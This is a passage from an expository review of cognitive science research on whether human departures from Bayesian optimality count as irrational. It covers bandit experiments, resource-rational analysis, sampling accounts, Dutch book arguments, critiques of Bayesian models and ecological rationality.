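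Acuña and Schrater compared four models: this learner, an agent certain that the machines were unrelated, an agent certain that they were coupled, and a rule that kept a running score for each machine and chose partly at random. The learner predicted choices best, although the scoring rule had five parameters fitted to each person and the learner had none apart from its starting belief about coupling. When both fixed agents favoured one machine and the learner favoured the other, people nearly always chose the learner's machine. These choices came earlier in a room than other choices, when there was most to learn about the room's type.

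The learner predicted most of the choices that looked like too little exploration. It predicted those that looked like too much exploration poorly, though better than the other models did. For 9.4% of all choices, no model predicted what people did. In most of these cases, people kept playing the worse machine despite the evidence. Uncertainty about the room doesn't explain this persistence. Acuña and Schrater suggest that the cause may be limited memory or a suspicion that the rates might change.

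If uncertainty about the task causes an error, people who understand and believe a full explanation of the task should stop making it. Hudja and Woods's participants were given such an explanation, yet they made far more non-myopic choices than the ideal agent. Either they did not believe or use it, or most of those choices had another cause.

### The case for saving effort

Clara knows the rules and could use all three chips, but doing so takes effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out a general way to decide whether a shortcut like hers is worthwhile. Among the methods a brain can carry out, the best is the one with the highest value of

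expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

Working out a better choice also takes time and attention that the person could have used for something else. If using all three chips raises Clara's accuracy from 70% to 78% on a $1 bet, it gains her about eight cents on average. She should look only at the last chip if she would pay more than that to avoid remembering the others.

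Working out the best method for a decision could take far more effort than the method saves. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to do this for each decision, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good methods for most situations. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* counters with a proof that the problem left to evolution is also intractable in general. This makes a perfectly efficient mind implausible, although evolution could still produce shortcuts that are good enough.

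To apply the idea, researchers state the problem, assume which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes, derive the best method and compare its predictions with people's behaviour. If the predictions fail, they may revise the assumed problem or the assumed limits. This is normal in science, but it means a single failure refutes only one set of assumptions. The test is stronger if researchers measure the time and effort independently or fix their assumptions about them before seeing people's choices. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a method for building models and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

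Holmes and Cohen concluded in 2014 that people making timed judgments about what they see gather more evidence than would maximize their reward per second. This result goes against the idea that people simply save effort.

### Deciding from one sample

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to people who don't calculate with a whole posterior distribution. They may instead imagine a few possibilities, sampled in proportion to their posterior probability, and take the action that works in most of them. If green has a posterior probability of 70%, one sample gives the 58% accuracy of probability matching. With three samples, at least two are green with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and accuracy rises to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 61.4%. Unlimited samples would give 70%.

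More samples always help a single decision, but they leave less time for other decisions. Suppose that carrying out a choice takes one second and that each sample adds to it:

| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Correct per minute at 0.1 s a sample | Correct per minute at 0.01 s a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 28.3 | 35.7 |
| 7 | 65% | 22.9 | 36.4 |
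| 15 | 68% | 16.3 | 35.5 |

The best number of samples is one if each takes a tenth of a second, and seven if each takes a hundredth. Vul and colleagues think the slower speed is realistic, because most experimental trials last a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

The best number of samples also depends on the payoffs. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, the best number at a tenth of a second rises from one to five in this example. Vul and colleagues get lower numbers because they average over all levels of certainty, and extra samples help most when the belief is near 70%. A person who is almost certain, or has almost no idea, gains little from a second sample.

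The argument is much weaker for the light-prediction task, where the odds never change. Someone who works out once that green is more likely can predict it every time without further thought, and get 42 right per minute. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that it makes sense to reuse samples when many decisions depend on the same information. Saving time could explain why someone makes one quick guess about a new problem, but not why they would guess afresh hundreds of times about the same two lights.

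Their main evidence comes from 25 earlier experiments on probability matching. For each experiment, they calculated how much more a person would earn by maximizing than by matching, and estimated how many samples would produce the observed choices. The potential gain and the estimated number of samples were positively correlated (0.61 on logarithmic scales), so people came closer to maximizing when there was more to gain. This fits their account, but it would also be expected if people concentrate harder for more money. The experiments also differed in many ways besides the stakes.

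Vul and colleagues also point to the spread of answers within groups. When people predict a cake's total baking time from how long it has been in the oven, their median answer is close to the Bayesian one, and their individual answers are spread out much like the posterior. Each person may know the whole distribution and draw one or two samples from it, or may know about only a few cakes. Two guesses by the same person resemble each other less when more time passes between them, as if the person had forgotten the first sample and drawn a new one. This favours sampling, because a fixed but mistaken belief about cakes would keep the guesses alike.

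### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should respond differently when the experimenter changes the task:

| Change | If noise is the cause | If a wrong assumption is the cause | If saving effort is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same evidence | Answers vary | Answers stay the same | Answers vary with sampling but not with a fixed shortcut |
| Convince people of the true rules | Little improvement | The error disappears | Little improvement |
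| Raise the stakes | No improvement if people are already as precise as they can be | No improvement | Fewer errors |

An error that people repeat every time can't be pure noise. If they still make it after a convincing explanation of the rules, misunderstanding the rules can't be the cause. If large rewards and ample time make no difference, people probably weren't saving effort, although they might still lack the capacity to do better. Experimenters often see a mixture of these causes, as in the repeated card sequences. Higher stakes may also reduce noise by making people pay attention, so the last row separates the causes less clearly than the others.

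Two experiments have tested sampling against other kinds of noise, and the simplest form of sampling did badly. If people computed the correct posterior and chose by drawing one sample from it, their variability would not depend on how many cards they had seen, but Drugowitsch and colleagues found that variability grew with every card. Stengård and van den Berg let the number of samples vary and found that sampling fitted better than flawless inference but clearly worse than general imprecision. Neither result rules out sampling at an earlier stage. If people use a few samples to interpret each card, the errors will build up as other noise in inference does, and Drugowitsch and colleagues mention this as a possible source of the noise they measured.

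Limited computation can also look like a wrong assumption. One example is the fading of old outcomes, which *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* derives from the cost of precise beliefs:

posterior ∝ (prior × likelihood)^[1/(*λ* + 1)]

where *λ* is the cost of precision. If *λ* is 0.25, the exponent is 0.8, and each outcome loses a fifth of its remaining weight whenever a new one arrives. A belief in change produces nearly the same fading, so a good fit to people's predictions can't settle which is at work.

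The formula also predicts equal weights for the prior and the new evidence. In Benjamin's averages for people who answered after every draw, the weights were 0.88 for the prior and 0.53 for the evidence. A penalty on precision alone would not produce that difference. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because those people knew the contents of the bags, whereas the formula describes people learning an unknown rate.

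Different kinds of mental effort lead to different errors. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021) models a person who estimates the bias of a coin from a series of flips. If holding precise beliefs takes effort, the person overestimates small probabilities on average, and the estimate keeps fluctuating because old flips lose influence. If seeing the coin as unpredictable takes effort, the person underestimates small probabilities, and the error settles at a fixed size. Researchers therefore can't predict how limited computation will affect judgments of rare events without specifying which beliefs take effort. According to the paper, most experiments on how people infer probabilities have used events with an even chance. To separate the two kinds of effort, researchers would need to test the same people on a range of probabilities, including small ones.

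## Whether departures from the optimum are irrational

Anna, Ben and Clara all earn less than the ideal agent, but they may not all be irrational. Ben reasons correctly from a false belief, and Clara may be right that a few more cents aren't worth the effort. Researchers disagree about whether the ideal agent is a fair standard for people like them, and some want to stop asking the question.

### Sure losses and measured ones

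One defence of the Bayesian standard is that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives each of Edwards's two bags a 60% chance of being the one in use. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bag is mostly red, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is mostly blue. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they spend $1.20 to get $1.

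A similar set of bets can guarantee a loss for people who revise their beliefs too little. Dana knows that a single chip should make her 70% sure of the bag that matches its colour, but that she will be only 60% sure. Before the draw, a bookmaker sells her two tickets at 70 cents each. One pays $1 if the bag is mostly red, with a refund if the chip turns out to be blue. The other pays $1 if the bag is mostly blue, with a refund if the chip is red. Dana thinks both prices are fair. After the draw, she gets a refund on one ticket. She now values the other at only 60 cents and sells it back at that price, so she loses 10 cents whichever colour comes up. If she revised too much, the bookmaker could profit by reversing the trades.

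The same kind of argument applies to preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps would have what they started with and three cents less. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency requirements chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities.

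Real people seldom meet a bookmaker who knows how they will revise their beliefs, and they can always refuse to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal an inconsistency, since Dana puts two prices on the same ticket in the same circumstances. A more serious limitation is that consistent people can still do badly. Ben is consistent but loses as much reward as Clara. A bookmaker could win money from Ben by betting that the bag will stay the same, but this isn't a Dutch book, because Ben would win if the bag changed.

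The case for the standard therefore also needs evidence that departures leave people worse off. In experiments they often do, as with the students who earned 10% to 25% less than they could have when buying coloured balls. Bowers and Davis (2012) criticize Bayesian theories of the mind in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, but they accept Bayes' rule as the right way to calculate a probability and give a medical example. A cancer affects 0.5% of patients, and a test detects 99.5% of cases but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has a 33% chance of having cancer. In a similar problem from 1982, 95 out of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the test's detection rate. Doctors who made that mistake in this example would tell every patient who tested positive that they almost certainly had cancer, when about two in three were healthy.

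The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be irrational, because norms of reasoning are derived from human intuitions. On this view, errors are slips by people who are competent to reason correctly, though a doctor's slip harms the patient as much as incompetence would. Probability matching partly fits Cohen's account, since many people who matched recognised the better strategy when someone described it to them.

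### Optimal under some assumptions

Critics' main objection is that consistency leaves the prior open, so researchers who choose the prior and the utility after seeing people's choices can call almost any behaviour optimal. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, call rational Bayesian models "significantly unconstrained", partly because researchers generally don't base their assumptions about the environment on measurements.

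Bowers and Davis illustrate the problem with a 2009 study of soccer penalty kicks by Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie. Goalkeepers usually jump early, although they save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going. Kickers usually shoot low, although they score most often when they aim for the upper corners. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie concluded that the players were choosing optimally for a different objective, because a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal after standing still, and a kicker feels worse about missing the net than about a save. This is plausible, but researchers would also have called the players' choices optimal if they had maximized saves and goals.

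Rahnev and Denison support the objection with the complete class theorem from statistics. They write that for any likelihood, cost function and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal. This claim is too strong, because the theorem roughly covers only rules that no other rule dominates. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

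Clara's rule of following the last of three chips fails this condition. It is right 70% of the time whichever bag is in use, while following the majority is right 78% of the time. No prior over the two bags can make Clara's rule optimal, because she would have to start at least 70% sure of the red bag to say red after two blues and a red, and at least 70% sure of the blue bag to say blue after two reds and a blue. A different likelihood can make the rule optimal, as Ben's belief that the bag may change does. The critics are therefore right about models in which the researcher can freely choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility, but their case is weaker when the experiment fixes two of the three.

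Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that critics confuse the Bayesian framework with the models people build in it. One experiment can refute a particular model but not the framework, just as one experiment could not refute the germ theory of disease. They add that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, such as a neural network's architecture and training, and that Bayesian assumptions attract criticism because they are easy to see.

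They also defend Bayesian models as explanations of function. A Bayesian model can explain why a mental process works without describing its mechanism, just as aerodynamics explains why a wing needs certain properties without describing the bird's muscles and bones. These models can also make predictions for new tasks. For example, if people learn and remember in a Bayesian way, information passed from person to person should gradually come to match what people expected beforehand. Researchers can test this prediction with any kind of material.

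The history of one model supports both sides. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained why objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. They proposed that people expect most things to move slowly and rely more on this prior when they can't see well, though they admitted having no direct evidence for it. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast, so the model had made a prediction that could fail. But Stocker and Simoncelli responded that a prior with a different shape at high speeds would fit such a result. A changed prior deserves belief only if it then predicts something else. Sin and colleagues' model of stopping did better by this standard, because it closely predicted the thresholds of new groups.

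Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, deny that anyone holds the extreme view that Jones and Love attack. Griffiths and colleagues similarly write that not "even the most fervent Bayesian" believes people are optimal. Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that, in practice, researchers take a model's success both as evidence of optimality and as an explanation of function.

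The defence works for Bayesian models as science, but it means giving up an easy argument for human rationality. If researchers choose a prior because it makes people's choices optimal, a good fit can't also show that the choices were rational. To show that, they have to establish the prior separately, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did in 2006 when they collected real data on quantities such as baking times and compared people's predictions with what those data implied.

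### When a simple rule does better

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues object to the standard itself. They consider a rule rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, a property they call ecological rationality. Savage applied his theory to "small worlds", in which a person can list every possible state and consequence in advance. Outside the laboratory people usually can't do this, and an elaborate calculation based on the wrong list may do worse than a simple rule. For example, a fielder running to catch a high ball can keep adjusting to one visual angle instead of calculating the ball's path.

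The three-chip problem shows how a misapplied optimum can lose. Suppose the experimenter sometimes replaces the bag between draws with one picked at random, and the task is to name the bag that supplied the last chip. Someone who wrongly believes that the bag never changes will follow the majority, while Clara follows the last chip:

| Chance of replacement before each new draw | Majority of three chips | Last chip only |
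|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 70% |
| 20% | 73% | 70% |
| 40% | 69% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 70% |

Clara's rule does better once the chance of replacement exceeds about one third. In general, simple rules have an advantage when the assumptions behind the calculation are badly wrong, or when a person has to estimate many quantities from little experience and will get some of them wrong.

A Bayesian can answer that the assumptions are at fault. An agent that knew the chance of replacement would use the better rule in every row, and one that didn't could learn that chance from experience. Clara also needs some information about how often the bag changes to know when to use her rule, because it is worse than the majority when replacements are rare. But the Bayesian agent can learn only about possibilities that its prior includes, so its calculation could still go wrong if the experimenter did something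 it had never considered, such as hiding the blue chips after each red one.

Griffiths and colleagues also argue that a collection of special-purpose rules will produce contradictions. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed that people decide which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first that favours one city. Griffiths and colleagues ask what would stop someone from using one rule to conclude that Berlin is larger than Hamburg because it is a capital, and another to conclude that capitals are generally smaller than other cities. The laws of probability would rule out that combination. This is a good reason to want some consistency among beliefs, but Griffiths and colleagues describe human knowledge as coherent "at least locally and partially". People may be able to tolerate a few contradictions if they rarely have to act on the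 conflicting beliefs at once.

Ecological rationality is a weaker defence in many of the experiments described here. Hudja and Woods told participants exactly how the computer set the odds, so nobody had to guess at unknown probabilities. Anyone defending participants' mistakes would have to show that the same habits work well elsewhere. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that researchers should sample tasks from everyday life as carefully as they sample people. Few have, so there is little evidence on how well these habits work outside the laboratory.

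### Described and experienced problems

Even within the laboratory, the method affects how rational people seem. Lejarraga and Hertwig compared the experiments in Peterson and Beach's favourable 1967 review with those in Kahneman and Tversky's four founding papers:

| | Experiments in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | 163 | 30 |
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
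| Gave practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects such as chips or cards | 66% | 3% |
| Median number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |

The two groups of experiments used payments about equally often, so money is unlikely to explain their different conclusions. The rest of the 604 experiments, on Bayesian reasoning and three other topics, came later and mostly used written descriptions, as Kahneman and Tversky had. Experiments on Bayesian reasoning after 1974 collected a median of seven answers per person.

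Direct comparisons suggest that people judge probabilities more accurately when they learn from experience than from a description. In 2017 Armstrong and Spaniol taught 160 adults about medical tests, either with a written summary of the statistics or with a series of individual cases. Errors were about five times larger with the summary. Schulze and Hertwig found that adults gave the Bayesian answer 18% of the time after a description and 79% after experience. Physicians also use base rates they have learned at work. In a 1981 study, those who had learned from their own practice that pneumonia was rare relied heavily on that fact in their diagnoses.

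These comparisons don't prove that experience makes people better at using Bayes' rule. Someone who has seen a series of patients can remember how many of those with positive tests were ill, so they don't have to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test. Natural frequencies help in a similar way. The studies do show that people can often reach the right answer when information comes in a convenient form, which is a reason not to conclude from written problems that people handle uncertainty badly in general.

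Learning from experience also causes errors. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. Someone who has one bad result with an option may avoid it and never discover that it is usually good, which psychologists call the hot-stove effect. Most of the bandit, urn and stopping tasks in the earlier sections gave people plenty of experience, and people still fell short of the optimum. The move to written problems may have made people look worse than they are, but it can't explain those results.

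Sometimes the researchers' benchmark is wrong. A well-known 1985 study concluded that basketball fans were wrong to believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Miller and Sanjurjo later found an error in the comparison. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of making each shot and takes three. Of the eight equally likely sequences, six include a shot that follows a hit. If we calculate the share of those shots that go in for each of the six sequences, the average is 5/12, or 42%. A player who hits half of the shots that follow a hit is therefore doing better than chance would predict in such a short record. After correcting for this in the original data, Miller and Sanjurjo found that the hit rate was about 12 percentage points higher after three hits than after three misses.

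Edwards, whose experiments on conservatism helped start the search for errors, wrote in 1983 that he was "ashamed about my own role in starting it off" and complained that the conclusions had spread without their caveats.

### The case for dropping the question

Rahnev and Denison think researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal. They consider three ways of defining the term and find a problem with each:

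- **By the experimenter's assumptions.** This may demand too much, because people can't always set aside priors formed over a lifetime.
- **By what the person can control.** This is fairer, but researchers seldom know what a person can control.
- **By the person's own prior, likelihood and costs.** This demands too little. Someone who closed their eyes and guessed would count as optimal, because guessing is the best response to having no information.

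People may care about things the experimenter doesn't measure, such as boredom, or may prefer avoiding the worst outcome to getting the best average. Rahnev and Denison propose that researchers build models of what people actually do, giving the prior, the likelihood and the cost function as much attention as the decision rule, and then test each assumption in new experiments. The long-term goal is a single model that predicts behaviour in many perceptual tasks, whether or not that behaviour is optimal.

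Stocker (2019), in *Credo for optimality*, agrees that the distinction between optimal and suboptimal is poorly defined, but objects that researchers found many of their best models by assuming optimality and should keep the assumption, adding the brain's limits to it. Several other commentators made similar arguments. When people fall short of the predicted optimum, a researcher who assumes optimality has to look for a missing constraint and may find a real one.

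In their response, Rahnev and Denison accept that assuming people are optimal can be a useful way to generate hypotheses, provided that researchers test each proposed constraint separately and don't then present optimality as a finding. They also suggest that much of the disagreement is about words. All the commentators seemed to believe that behaviour is sensible, meaning that it generally serves people's goals within their limits. Few, if any, believed that one could predict all behaviour by working out the best possible action. For example, when a person can have one marshmallow now or two later, either choice is sensible, but at most one is the best possible choice for that person.

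Their proposal suits the study of perception, where researchers mainly want to know how the system works. It is less satisfactory when people are choosing for money or treating patients, because one can then ask whether they could have done better by their own goals with the information they had. This question doesn't require a general definition of optimality. For example, a student who pays for four $1 balls when one would be enough ends up with less money, and would probably want to know that buying fewer was better.

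### What a limited person ought to do

Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Griffiths and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible even for recognising smells, since people have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and can recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours. A natural fallback is to require people to come as close to Bayes' rule as they can. Stengård and van den Berg similarly describe perception as Bayesian in principle but imperfect in execution.

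Advising people to come as close to the Bayesian optimum as they can may be wrong, because correcting one error can make another more harmful. In Guo and Yu's fishing example, pessimism about untried holes helped students who chose probabilistically. Correcting the pessimism without changing how they chose would have made them pick the good hole far less often. A person with limited abilities should look for the policy that earns the most among those they can carry out, even if it relies on some beliefs that are further from the Bayesian ones.

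Resource-rational accounts subtract a penalty for thinking from the reward. They can make too many choices count as rational, because a researcher who may set the penalty at any level can explain a $5 loss by saying that the person disliked the effort by more than $5. *Post hoc rationalism in science* warns of a general tendency to describe judgments as rational and optimal only after the data are known. As with a convenient prior, researchers need to measure the penalty separately or use it to predict choices in another task.

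Some errors are hard to justify even with a generous allowance for saved effort. People who keep matching their guesses to the probabilities after learning that green is more likely can't be excused this way, because always guessing green is less work. Saving effort also can't explain why students bought extra balls at $1 each, since every ball took another two seconds. It is a more convincing justification for students who stopped early when balls cost 10 cents, because they saved time as well as money.

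Even a good excuse for departing from the optimum applies only to particular situations. Ignoring a base rate may be reasonable in casual conversation, where a wrong guess does no harm. It is harder to excuse when a doctor is choosing a treatment, because more is at stake and the doctor can work out in about a minute how many of 1,000 patients would test positive with the disease and how many without it.
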